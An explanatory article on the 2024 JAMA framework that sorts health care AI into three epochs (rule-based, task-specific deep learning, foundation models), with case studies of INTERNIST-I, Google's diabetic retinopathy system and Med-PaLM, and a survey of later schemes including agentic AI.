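# Three Epochs of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care: the 2024 framework of Howell, Corrado and DeSalvo

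## What the 2024 article says and where it came from

*Three Epochs of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, by Michael Howell, Greg Corrado and Karen DeSalvo, is a short article published on 16 January 2024 in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association (volume 331, issue 3, pages 242–244). All three authors worked at Google. They wrote for health care leaders who have to decide where, when and how to deploy artificial intelligence (AI), and sorted the field into three kinds, called AI 1.0, AI 2.0 and AI 3.0. The account below follows the article's abstract and the talks and interviews in which Howell has presented its ideas.

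The term "AI" covers programs that have little in common. One hospital may run a set of if-then rules that suggests drug orders, a program that looks for disease in scans, and a chatbot that drafts letters. Howell and colleagues argue that the kinds of AI differ markedly in their capabilities and risks, so knowing which kind is which may help the people who make decisions about them. They warn that any heuristic omits details and loses nuance. The framework is a rule of thumb for executives, and it would be unfair to judge it as a computer scientist's taxonomy.

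### The three epochs

AI 1.0 covers two older kinds of program, symbolic AI and probabilistic models. In symbolic AI, people write what they know as rules for the computer to follow. A probabilistic model might combine how common a disease is with how often a symptom occurs in people with and without the disease to calculate the probability that a patient has it.

AI 2.0 begins with deep learning. A deep learning model is a network of many layers of simple calculations, and in this epoch it learns from examples labelled with the accepted answer, the "ground truth". Howell and colleagues describe these models as task-specific. Each does one task, usually classifying (does this scan show a tumour?) or predicting.

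AI 3.0 is the epoch of foundation models and generative AI. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and users can apply to many tasks. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are foundation models that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The authors see new risks as well as new abilities in this epoch. Their example of a risk is hallucination, meaning plausible output that is false or made up.

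### A puppy, a muffin and a note for the patient's mother

The plainest explanation of how the three kinds differ comes from Howell's slides for *the history of artificial intelligence … and diagnosis?* (2024), a talk he gave that July. He takes one silly problem, telling a puppy from a muffin, through all three epochs. (The pictures come from a 2016 Twitter post by Karen Zak, and the two look more alike than one would think.)

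In AI 1.0, a programmer writes out the facts, such as that a puppy has four legs, two ears, one tail and fur, and a muffin has none of these. The program checks whatever it is given against this list. All the knowledge in the system comes from the programmer, and the list is useful only once someone or something has counted the legs. Counting them in a photograph is hard because a computer receives the image as a grid of coloured dots, and a puppy asleep in a ball may show no legs.

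In AI 2.0, developers collect pictures and label each one "This is a puppy" or "This is a muffin" instead of listing the features of each. The model guesses a label, and the training procedure compares the guess with the correct one and adjusts the numbers inside the network (the weights) so that the next guess is a little closer. After many rounds, the model can classify a picture that wasn't in its training data. On Howell's slide, the result is 99% muffin and 1% puppy. The model is "task-specific" because it can only choose between the labels it was trained on. Given a photograph of a kitten, it would still divide its 100% between puppy and muffin.

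For AI 3.0, the slide shows an instruction to read a huge stack of documents and web pages and then come back. The user asks the model to explain the difference between a puppy and a muffin, and it starts writing, "A puppy is …". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Physician of Tomorrow*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Doctor's Art, Howell called such a model a next-word prediction engine at heart. The training procedure hides the next word in a text, lets the model guess, reveals the word and adjusts the weights. No one has to label the examples, because the correct answer is already in the text. Repeating this over an enormous body of writing produces a model that can continue almost any text, including text that opens with a question.

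The slide simplifies AI 1.0 by showing only hand-written rules and leaving out the probabilistic models that the article puts in the same epoch. It also changes the task, from sorting pictures in the first two systems to explaining a difference in words in the third. The example therefore compares ways of learning but doesn't show which system would sort the pictures best.

The article's own example is closer to hospital work. Suppose a doctor gives a model a note about a patient with the prompt "Write this note for a specialist consultant", and then tries "Write this note for the patient's mother". Howell and colleagues point out that the two prompts will produce markedly different content. The first version would probably keep the laboratory values and abbreviations, while the second would probably drop most of them and explain what happens next. Nobody collects new data or adjusts the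 model's weights between the two requests. The instruction is part of the text that the model continues, so changing the instruction changes the continuation.

Howell told The Doctor's Art that in the previous epoch, a hospital that had a breast cancer detector and also wanted to screen for lung cancer would have needed a new set of data and 20 to 40 engineers working for a year. With a foundation model, the user can have the model do a new task by typing a sentence.

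"Without retraining" means that users don't have to retrain the model, though developers still may. In *What AI's Rapid Progress Means for Healthcare and Health Information* (2023), an interview with the medical education company Osmosis, Howell described how Google's teams further trained PaLM, a general language model, for medicine, using material such as questions like those in medical licensing exams.

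### The authors and their interests

Howell is a lung and intensive care physician who spent most of his career on the quality and safety of hospital care. In his first job after his fellowship, he was responsible for quality and safety in the nine adult intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. He later became chief quality officer at University of Chicago Medicine. He told Osmosis that patients in septic shock in Boston were waiting too long for antibiotics, and everyone blamed the time the pharmacy took to approve the drugs. A project manager followed an order down to the basement and found that the label printer faced away from the technician. She turned it ninety degrees and had the unit keep the nine most used stable antibiotics upstairs, and the delays fell sharply.

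He also experienced the shift from the first epoch to the second himself. Around 2010 he supervised doctoral students who tried to apply neural networks to electronic health records. It went so badly, he told The Doctor's Art, that he shut down machine learning work in his laboratory for the next five years. The advances that made deep learning practical came just afterwards. By the time he joined Google in October 2017, the company had found that machine learning worked on health care data.

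Greg Corrado, a research scientist at Google, co-authored the 2013 work that introduced word2vec. This method turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Howell credits word2vec with letting researchers do mathematics on words and with large improvements in machine translation.

Karen DeSalvo was acting assistant secretary for health and national coordinator for health information technology under President Obama, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, and she became Google's first chief health officer in 2019. When they wrote the article, Howell was chief clinical officer and she was his superior. She retired in 2025 and he succeeded her. A September 2025 podcast listing from JAMA+ AI Conversations gives his title as chief health officer, as does Google Research's page *Michael D. Howell, MD MPH*.

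Google has a commercial stake in the decisions the article addresses, and Howell discloses in his slides that he owns equity in Alphabet, Google's parent company. In August 2023 he was already describing the use of a generative search product from Google's cloud division at the Mayo Clinic, a large American health system. Hughes (2026) reported in *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare* that the same division launched a platform of agentic AI in November 2026, meaning systems that pursue a goal over several steps and choose tools and actions as they go. Google promotes the platform as a way to automate clinical and administrative tasks.

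This competing interest probably doesn't count much against the framework's technical core, since anyone can check that a program trained to grade retinal photographs cannot write a letter to a patient's mother. It matters more for the article's claim that generative AI is "a major revolution" with tremendous potential to improve care. It may also have influenced which evidence Howell chose for his talks. The only AI 3.0 systems he names in his July 2024 slides are Med-PaLM, Med-PaLM 2 and AMIE, all medical language models from Google.

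### From an interview to a framework

Howell described most of the idea five months before the article, in the Osmosis interview of 23 August 2023. He laid out what he called an arc. Symbolic AI came first, before 2010 or 2011, and his example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. The era of deep learning ran from roughly 2011 until 2022. After that came models he called generative AI, foundation models, large language models and multimodal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text). He said he was lumping these together for the purposes of the conversation. He also drew the central contrast, between AI built around one task and generalist AI that people can adapt without retraining it on large numbers of examples. He illustrated it with prompts that told a model to act like a television host or a podcast interviewer. The numbered labels and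 the mention of probabilistic models came later.

The 2022 starting date for AI 3.0 is a little odd on technical grounds. Modern foundation models rest on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, in the middle of what Howell calls the deep learning era. Because transformers are neural networks, AI 3.0 models are also deep learning models. Word2vec, from 2013, complicates the boundary too, since it learns from unlabelled text but Howell counts it among the advances of AI 2.0. The boundary seems to follow the moment when the new abilities became obvious to everybody. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Howell told Osmosis in August 2023 that the past ten months had felt, in some ways, like more progress than the past ten years.

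Soon afterwards, JAMA's editor in chief, Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, interviewed Howell about the evolution of AI for JAMA Medical News (2023) on 20 September. She spoke with him again for a 13-minute podcast, JAMA Clinical Reviews' *How Artificial Intelligence Has Evolved and the Implications for Health Care* (2024), released on the same day as the article in January.

On 25 July 2024 Howell gave the keynote at a workshop on diagnosis held by the National Academies, the body that advises the US government on science and medicine. He presented the framework as a history, beginning with Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. That paper cites an article from the British Medical Journal, which Howell took as a sign that medicine and AI had been linked from the start. Frueh (2024), in *Workshop Explores the ‘Opportunity and Perils’ of Using AI in Medical Diagnosis*, reports that he dated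 the rapid progress in image recognition from around 2011. The slides highlight 2012 and compare that year's best entries without deep learning in ImageNet, an image recognition contest, with the deep learning results. They also include a borderline case, IBM's Watson, which combined more than a hundred techniques to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and which Howell described as bridging into the second epoch.

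When he retold the story on The Doctor's Art in 2025, he dated the deep learning decade less precisely, starting it in 2010, 2011 or 2012 and ending it somewhere between 2020 and 2022. He listed handling images and sound among the abilities of AI 3.0, as he had in 2023, and added explaining an answer in a way that resembles thinking. As in every earlier version, he distinguished AI 2.0 from AI 3.0 by whether a new task needs a new dataset or only a new instruction.

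On one of the July 2024 slides, under the heading of the most important point, Howell wrote that the technical details "matter to decision making". In the abstract, Howell and colleagues discuss capabilities and risks, but they do not say how a hospital should evaluate a system from any of the epochs, who should approve it or who should monitor it afterwards.

Howell also treated those questions as unresolved in his talk. According to the official workshop summary, the National Academies' *Diagnosis in the Era of Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he described methods for evaluating AI models, a thoughtful regulatory framework and the use of AI to improve health equity as part of the field's future. He does have firm views on testing from his years in hospital quality. He told The Doctor's Art that the risky moment comes when something seems obviously correct, and that a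 hospital introducing a change has to check for unintended effects. But he was speaking about health care in general, before the conversation turned to the three epochs.

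## The case for sorting medical AI by how it learns

"Each epoch's models learn differently," Howell wrote on a July 2024 slide, shortly after one about technical details and decision making. The two claims fit together if how a system learns determines how it fails, because a hospital choosing a system mostly needs to know how it will fail. When people type in the knowledge, the errors are missing or mistaken entries, which somebody can look up. A network that learned from labelled pictures has no entries to read, so the hospital has to compare its answers with the right ones, preferably on its own patients. A model that learned to continue text writes its mistakes as fluently as its correct answers, and many of its tasks have no single right answer.

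The argument is easiest to judge on real systems, and each epoch has one whose developers published a detailed test.

### INTERNIST-I

In the 1970s Jack Myers, a prominent physician at the University of Pittsburgh, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, tried to put Myers's diagnostic skill into a program. Their program, INTERNIST-I, covered all of internal medicine, while other diagnostic programs of the time handled narrow problems such as abdominal pain. Myers recalls in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that people jokingly called it "Jack in the box" because Pople had modelled it on the way Myers reasoned.

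Miller, Pople and Myers published the first systematic evaluation in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (1982). By then the team had spent 15 person-years writing profiles of more than 500 diseases. A profile lists the findings that can occur with a disease and gives each finding two numbers. The first rates how strongly the finding points to the disease, and the second rates how often patients with the disease have it. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, fever has a 0 out of 5 for the first and a 4 for the second. A fever therefore adds only 1 point to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, because so many illnesses cause fever, but a normal temperature subtracts 15, because most patients with the disease have a fever.

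The program also deducts points for any finding the disease doesn't explain. It then compares the leading disease with others that would explain the same findings. If the leader is at least 90 points ahead, the program accepts it. Otherwise, it usually asks the doctor for more information. All the numbers in the profiles are human judgements. Miller and colleagues say the medical literature contained no real figures in most cases.

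The test used case records from Massachusetts General Hospital that the New England Journal of Medicine had published in 1969. In each record, an invited expert, called the discussant, works through a difficult case before a pathologist reveals the answer. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-I got 25 of them right, the hospital's clinicians 28 and the discussants 35. These totals include correct first guesses as well as firm diagnoses. The program also made 11 wrong diagnoses, while the clinicians and the discussants made 13 each.

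The choice of cases helped the program. Miller and colleagues went through 42 cases and dropped the 23 that had a major diagnosis missing from the knowledge base. That was fair as a test of the program's reasoning, but a hospital would have had to deal with those patients too. The team estimated that the profiles covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Even at 75%, the chance of covering all the diagnoses in a case with three is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%.

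The evaluators concluded that the program wasn't reliable enough for clinical use, and they listed its deficiencies:

- It could not reason about anatomy or about the order of events in time.
- It worked on one problem area at a time and never formed an overview of a patient with several.
- It sometimes attributed findings to the wrong causes. This was its greatest failing in the test, with six instances.
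- It could not explain its "thinking".
- It often missed how severe a finding or a disease was, and it counted related findings twice.

In one case the patient had low blood potassium, which can bring on hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain in people with liver disease. The program reversed this, treating the encephalopathy as the cause of the low potassium, and never searched for the real cause. Miller and colleagues knew that this happened because the profiles mixed factors that lead to a disease with findings that result from it. They also knew that listing the two separately would fix the problem.

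Few developers of later systems could trace an error this precisely. A hospital considering a system like this can ask which diseases it covers, who set the weights and when they last revised them. But reading the rules isn't enough to catch every error. The team had written every profile itself, and the evaluation still turned up missing findings and wrong weights.

### Google's system for diabetic retinopathy

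Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Screening programmes photograph the back of the eye, grade the damage and refer patients with moderate or worse disease to a specialist. This task suits deep learning well because the question is the same for every patient and specialists can supply the answer. Google's team published a paper on its system in JAMA in 2016. Howell described it to Osmosis as one of the journal's ten most influential papers of the decade.

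Much of the earlier work had relied on experts to specify what a program should look for. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) instead trained a neural network to find its own features in 128,175 retinal photographs, each graded three to seven times by members of a panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. The network gives each new photograph a number between 0 and 1, and the developers choose the threshold above which a patient needs a referral. A lower threshold misses fewer patients but sends more healthy ones to the specialist.

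At the threshold meant for screening, the system found 97.5% of the referable cases among new photographs from American screening sites (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 93.4% of the rest (its specificity). The figures were 96.1% and 93.9% on photographs from three French hospitals. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* later compared the system with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The system caught 97% of referable cases and the graders 74%, though the graders raised slightly fewer false alarms.

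The ground truth for each test photograph in the 2016 study was the majority decision of seven or eight ophthalmologists. When most of the eight graders of the American photographs favored referral, they were unanimous only 19.6% of the time, so some of the system's apparent errors may be ordinary disagreements between doctors. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know which features the network was using, and that it might miss eye diseases outside its training. A buyer can't resolve either uncertainty by inspecting the network's 22 million parameters.

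These tests used stored images. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked the system after it had screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu. American ophthalmologists graded photographs from a random sample of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. For severe or worse retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded four of the severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also triggers a referral, so it missed none of these patients. It failed to refer 3.7% of patients with any sight-threatening disease, a broader group that includes those with swelling at the centre of the retina. Greg Corrado, co-author of the three-epoch article, also co-wrote this paper and both Med-PaLM papers below.

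The accuracy figures come from the easier photographs. Brant and colleagues kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, and they calculated accuracy only on those clear enough to grade. The system rejected 20.9% of photographs as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. Among patients over 60, it rejected about a third. Patients whose photographs were rejected also needed a referral, which takes time and money in a region short of specialists. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes similar problems in a Thai study, where a deep learning system rejected between 8% and 39% of images and poor lighting and weak connections disrupted the screening.

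A health service can run this kind of test itself to compare competing products. In *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), Australian researchers tested Google's system, RetCAD and SELENA+ on the same photographs of 94 people in the remote Pilbara region, most of them First Nations Australians. Google's system caught all 39 images with referable disease and cleared 94.8% of the rest. RetCAD caught 97.4% and cleared 97.0%. SELENA+, whose training data came largely from Chinese patients, caught 91.7% and cleared only 80.8%. Google's system rejected 2% of the photographs as ungradable, a tenth of its rate in India.

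The percentages are rough because there were so few diseased eyes, but they differed among three products that use the same general type of neural network and belong to the same epoch. A buyer who knows that a product is AI 2.0 knows which test to run but can't predict the result from that label.

The buyer also has to repeat the test, because cameras and patients change, and Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a model may degrade it. They recommend that companies monitor their systems in use and publish the results.

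### Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2

Researchers can also give a generative model a test with fixed answers, but the score covers only a small part of what people will use the model for. Google's results from 2022 and 2023 illustrate this.

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, whose usual pass mark is about 60%. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) reported that Flan-PaLM, a general Google model tuned to follow instructions, scored 67.6% on MedQA. They then had it answer 140 questions from the public, of the kind people type into a search engine (one of Howell's examples is the best diet for someone with rosacea). But clinicians judged that 29.7% of its answers could lead to harm, compared with 5.7% of the answers written by other clinicians.

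The team then adapted the model to medicine using a small number of example answers and called the result Med-PaLM. The share of potentially harmful answers fell to 5.9%. The share in line with the scientific consensus rose from 61.9% to 92.6%, almost the same as the clinicians' 92.9%. Only one clinician rated each answer, so small differences like this one mean little.

Med-PaLM 2 followed in May 2023. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was built on a newer general model and scored up to 86.5% on MedQA, compared with 67.2% for the first Med-PaLM. Howell's slides round these scores to 87% and 67%. The team also used a procedure that a doctor who types a question once doesn't get. The model wrote 11 explained answers to a question, received them all back as input and wrote 33 refined ones, and the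 most common answer counted.

Physicians also compared Med-PaLM 2's answers with physicians' answers to 1,066 questions from the public. They preferred the model's answers on eight of nine dimensions, including factual accuracy, reasoning and low likelihood of harm, and judged them closer to the medical consensus 72.9% of the time. The comparison was reasonably fair to the physicians who wrote answers, since they had no time limit and could look things up, but they were writing for an average reader, with no particular patient or clinical setting in mind. On 240 questions designed to provoke harmful or biased answers, raters considered 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers low in risk, compared with 79.4% of Med-PaLM's.

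A physician's comparison of two short essays is much looser evidence than a retinal grade. An ophthalmologist assigns a photograph one of five grades, while the physician has to weigh accuracy against omissions and possible harm. The result also doesn't apply to other tasks, so a hospital that wanted to use Med-PaLM 2 to summarise patient records would need new raters and new criteria.

The older method still works for a generative model when the question has a definite answer. Howell's slides describe a November 2023 trial in which Google researchers used the New England Journal's case records, the same series Miller and colleagues had used to test INTERNIST-I. They randomly assigned 20 internists to work with ordinary resources such as internet search, or with those plus a language model. A pathologist's diagnosis can be used to check a language model's answer as well as a rule-based system's,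 so the right test depends at least as much on the task as on how the system learns.

Medical models passed these scores long ago. Even in 2023, the base version of GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 86.1% on MedQA, and *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* puts GPT-4 above 90% by 2024. Scores that high hardly distinguish one model from another, and researchers have moved on to other problems. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support*, from September 2026, names the difficulty of tracing an answer to its source and the lack of support for languages with few medical resources.

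### Hallucination and automation bias

Of the three kinds of failure, hallucination has the clearest link to how the system learned. Howell explained the link in his September 2023 JAMA interview, which Healthcare Innovation covered in *Two Physician Leaders Look at the Dangers of Clinical AI* (2023). He said that a model that predicts the next word doesn't look things up in PubMed, the public index of medical research. When the text so far makes a journal reference likely, the model produces words that are plausible in a reference, so the result looks just like a citation even if the article doesn't exist.

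INTERNIST-I and the retinopathy system can both be badly wrong, but neither can invent a disease. INTERNIST-I could only name diseases from its list, and the retinopathy system can only choose among its fixed grades.

One partial remedy is to measure how consistent the model's answers are. In the first Med-PaLM study, Singhal and colleagues had Flan-PaLM answer each exam question 41 times and withheld the answer when the attempts disagreed too much. With 45% of the answers withheld, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%. This method catches guesses that vary between attempts but misses mistakes the model repeats every time.

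Search has made a bigger difference. Howell's remark about PubMed applies to a model working alone, but many current products don't work that way. A chatbot with a search tool can query PubMed or a hospital's own guidelines, add the passages it finds to the text that the model continues, and attach links. An invented reference is then easier to catch because the reader can open the link. But the model still writes its summary by predicting words, so it can misstate a real paper or rely on a poor one. Someone has to check both that the source exists and that it supports the sentence.

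People may not do that checking. Howell calls automation bias an important patient safety issue and compares it to hospitals' adoption of electronic records, which ended deaths from illegible handwriting but made other kinds of error more likely. He thinks the risk is even greater when the machine sounds like a person. This part of the argument doesn't depend much on the epoch, since a technician can also defer to a wrong retinal grade, but a chatbot can give a persuasive explanation for its wrong answer. A promise that a clinician will review every output is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, unless the hospital has measured how many errors its reviewers catch.

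Howell also warned in the same interview that an update can improve a model in one area and make it worse in another. He compared this to his own career, saying that the longer he worked in intensive care, the worse he would have been at primary care. Brant and colleagues had the same worry about the retinopathy system, but a hospital can check that system by rerunning one set of photographs and counting the errors. A hospital that uses a single language model for letters, summaries and patients' questions has to retest all three uses, including those the update wasn't meant to change. This difference in testing is probably the best practical argument for separating AI 2.0 from AI 3.0.

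### Administrative work first

Howell's expectations about deployment are consistent with these risks. In August 2023 he told Osmosis that Google's newest medical models were not fully ready for clinical care, and that nobody would let a medical student practise alone just because they had passed the licensing exams. He expected health systems to use generative AI first for work away from the point of care, such as document searches and administrative tasks, and later for clinical work.

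A month later, in the JAMA interview, he mentioned prior authorisation, the approval that American doctors must get from an insurer before giving some treatments. Further ahead, he saw tools that would help clinicians avoid diagnostic delays or anchoring, which means sticking to a first diagnosis for too long. He compared such a tool to a nurse who taps the doctor on the shoulder and asks whether they really meant to do that.

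*The Potential and Perils of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Quality Improvement* (2024) also predicts that health care will begin with narrow, low-risk uses that automate workflows, but it places these uses at the point of care, whereas Howell mostly places them elsewhere.

Administrative uses of AI are not necessarily safe. Howell himself counts the badly placed label printer in Boston as an administrative problem, and he tells the story to show that better administration can save lives. By the same reasoning, administrative errors can endanger them. An authorisation request with an invented detail could delay a patient's treatment. A hospital choosing its first uses would do better to ask how quickly someone would notice a mistake and whether they could still undo it.

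## Other ways to sort medical AI, and how the article has been cited

The three epochs don't cover what people use a system for, which affects how quickly someone would notice a mistake. Other authors have sorted medical AI by its users, its function or how much it does on its own. Their schemes are alternatives to the three epochs rather than criticisms of them, and there doesn't seem to be a published rebuttal of the 2024 article.

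### A ready-made history

Two papers that cite the article use it for a short history of the field. One of them, *Writing the Future* (Marano, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), reviews attempts to use AI to detect Parkinson's disease from changes in handwriting. People with Parkinson's often write smaller and more slowly as the disease develops, sometimes years before other movement symptoms appear. One paragraph of the review retells the three epochs.

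The review's conclusions compare handwriting measurements and neural network designs, and do not use the epochs. The review found that pen pressure may distinguish patients from healthy people better than images of the finished writing do. This finding does not follow from the epochs, because a deep learning model could use either kind of data.

Many of the handwriting systems in the review learn from labelled examples but still rely on experts to choose what to measure. Simple statistical models of this kind fall into a gap in the framework, between the hand-coded rules of AI 1.0 and the deep networks of AI 2.0. Marano and colleagues widen the second epoch to include machine learning in general.

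Other authors had already given such models their own generation. The 2023 review *Learner-Centered Experience-Based Medical Education in an AI-Driven Society* lists symbolic AI as the first generation, statistical methods such as decision trees as the second, and deep learning as the third. Readers therefore need to know which list a number comes from, since "third-generation AI" could mean a retinal scanner in 2023 and "AI 3.0" meant a chatbot a few months later.

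An October 2026 paper on diabetes, *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, comes much closer to the scheme of Howell and colleagues. It sorts models by where their knowledge comes from, which is nearly the same as sorting by how they learn. In the first era, people estimated a few numbers for a risk formula that used facts such as age and blood pressure. Models in the second era learned from labelled data, and those in the third learned from large collections of unlabelled data. Deep learning begins in 2016 in the diabetes scheme but around 2011 in Howell's, presumably because a technique takes time to reach a medical specialty. The diabetes paper describes its boundaries as conventions.

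The article is also one of about 16,000 entries in Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, a standard bibliography of the history of medicine.

### AI 4.0

In the other citing paper, *From Chatbots to Co‐Scientists*, Liu and Peltz (2026) credit Howell and colleagues, summarize the first three epochs and argue that a fourth began in 2025. Both work in Stanford's anaesthesiology department, and their main interest is research.

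Their definition of AI 4.0 combines three features. The system uses extra computing power to work through a problem before it answers, whereas they describe AI 3.0 as answering in a single rapid pass. It divides the work among several agents, each with its own role, instructions or tools. It also produces new hypotheses that scientists can test, while earlier systems mostly summarised existing knowledge.

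Their main example is Google's AI co-scientist, which runs on Gemini 2.0. Some of its agents propose hypotheses, and others criticise and rank them. The system then refines the best ones, checks them against web searches and databases, and drafts a plan for an experiment. In one project, researchers used it to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. They tested its suggestions on organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Two of the system's three drugs reduced the scarring, while neither of the two chosen by the lead scientist did. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only five drugs and did not involve patients.

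Liu and Peltz expect such systems to make laboratory testing the bottleneck in research, because laboratories will fall behind if a system can quickly propose 100 plausible uses for old drugs. They therefore want universities to build automated laboratories that many research groups can share.

Whether the co-scientist needs a new epoch depends on what the epochs are for. If they sort systems by how they learn, it belongs to AI 3.0, because its underlying model is a foundation model and scientists give it a new disease to work on by typing an instruction. The change is in how its developers run the model after training.

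The 2025 boundary is also blurred. Google's researchers used extra computation on each exam question when they tested Med-PaLM 2 in 2023, and many ordinary chatbots now reason at length and search the web before they reply. AI 4.0 would include much of what hospitals can buy today if either ability were enough, but hardly any hospital software if a system must also produce new scientific knowledge.

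One of Liu and Peltz's own examples is hard to classify. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro lists of gene variants from 20 people with hearing loss and asked it to find the cause. Ear, nose and throat specialists agreed with 18 of its 20 choices, a result that could matter a great deal to patients who live far from a geneticist. But people supplied the model with both the variants and the diagnoses, which makes it seem more like AI 3.0. Liu and Peltz expect a later version to work partly on its own, from raw genetic data and the patient's record.

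They also change the meaning of AI 3.0. They include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but by the 2024 definitions it is closer to AI 2.0, because it does one task and learned it from proteins whose shapes scientists already knew. They say the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, regulates AI 3.0 as software that performs "a limited set of tasks", and they doubt whether it can regulate AI 4.0 agents at all. In the 2024 framework, software that performs a limited set of tasks is AI 2.0, while AI 3.0 can do many different tasks. A hospital leader who mixed up the two definitions might conclude that the FDA has a settled way of reviewing general-purpose chatbots.

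### What counts as an agent

A narrower proposal keeps the epochs and divides generative AI into systems that answer and systems that act. Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, contrasts the many steps of agentic AI with a chatbot's single output for one prompt. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, from March 2026, describes how developers build agentic systems by taking a generative model, often a language model, and adding components such as a memory and the ability to use other software.

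The word "agent" is popular, and people use it loosely. According to *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026), medical papers often confuse agents with predictive models, rule-based decision support or chatbots. Of the 58 sources in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, a November 2026 systematic review, only 12 evaluated systems with at least one clearly agentic ability, such as using tools or coordinating several steps. Another 24 dealt with borderline cases, including chatbots, and the other 22 were about policy, law or ethics. Readers who see a claim that "agents" work well in medicine may therefore want to check whether the study tested one.

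The best reason to distinguish agents from chatbots is that an agent's mistakes go through fewer checks before they reach the patient. When a chatbot suggests the wrong dose, a doctor still has to write the order. An agent with access to the ordering system might place the order itself, leaving a pharmacist or nurse to catch the error. *Beyond Automation*, from October 2026, makes this argument in general terms and extends it to robots, which act directly on the physical world. Its categories can overlap, and it does not present them as a fixed sequence.

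Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, go further and reject the idea of successive generations. They treat prediction, generation, the combination of different kinds of data, and goal-directed action as abilities that can coexist in one clinical system. For example, an agent could send a photograph to a retinal grading model, check the patient's medicines against hand-written rules and then draft a referral letter. This product would combine all three epochs, so a hospital could assign each part to an epoch but not the product as a whole.

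Baydili and colleagues conclude that evaluators must test the whole system, including the people in it. This is a difficulty for any scheme that sorts models, because hospitals increasingly buy systems that combine several. Professional bodies have begun to treat agents as a separate problem. Vaidya (2026) reported in October, in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, that the American Medical Association had published its own guidance when there was no federal regulation of agents.

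### Sorting by who uses the tool

Howell also co-wrote a report that sorts medical AI in another way, *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025). It resulted from a meeting to which JAMA invited developers, clinicians, regulators and others, about how to evaluate, regulate and monitor AI. A box near the beginning gives a familiar history, in which rules and prediction models came first, followed by deep learning, generative AI and agentic AI. Its example of agentic AI is Tesla's Autopilot, which is very different from the research assistants that Liu and Peltz have in mind.

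The report then puts the history aside and divides current tools into four categories:

- **Clinical** tools help clinicians diagnose or treat patients. Software that screens for diabetic retinopathy is one.
- **Direct-to-consumer** tools are for people with a health concern, who may never contact a doctor about it. An example is a phone app that diagnoses skin conditions.
- **Business operations** tools help a health system run, for instance by scheduling staff and patients.
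- **Hybrid** tools do more than one of these jobs. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes the note and the bill, and it may also suggest a diagnosis or treatment.

These groups suit the report's purpose because evidence and regulation differ widely between them. The FDA has cleared more than 1,200 clinical AI tools, mostly for medical imaging, and researchers have published many evaluations of clinical tools. There are more than 350,000 consumer health apps, many of which contain AI, but researchers have evaluated only a tiny fraction of them. Companies can often avoid regulatory requirements by describing an app as a general wellness product. The retinopathy software and the skin app could belong to the same epoch because both classify pictures, even though the amount of evidence supporting each is very different.

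The scheme is most useful in its business category. Angus and colleagues give the example of software that schedules operating rooms. It could change how long patients wait for urgent surgery, but nobody has to evaluate it before a hospital starts using it. If results got worse, the hospital might never connect the change with the software. Prior authorisation is a similar case, in which hospitals use AI to write the requests and insurers use AI to judge them. Many American doctors believe the insurers' tools harm patients, but Angus and colleagues found no studies of whether the tools have changed how often insurers refuse requests.

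The hybrid category is the weak point because it shows only that a tool has more than one purpose. It also covers language models that answer patients' messages and websites that help people book the right appointment. Hybrid tools are spreading very quickly, so a growing share of medical AI could end up in this group, the least informative of the four. Angus and colleagues think an interactive AI agent may soon accompany every conversation between a patient and a clinician in the United States.

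### Sorting by what the tool does

In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) write for clinicians who have to use tools someone else chose. They say the most useful way to sort medical AI is by function, not by algorithm, and they name five categories. Diagnostic AI interprets data such as X-rays and heart tracings. Predictive AI estimates the risk of events such as sepsis. Generative AI writes or summarises text. Operational AI handles tasks such as managing beds and staffing. Patient-facing AI includes symptom checkers and digital coaches.

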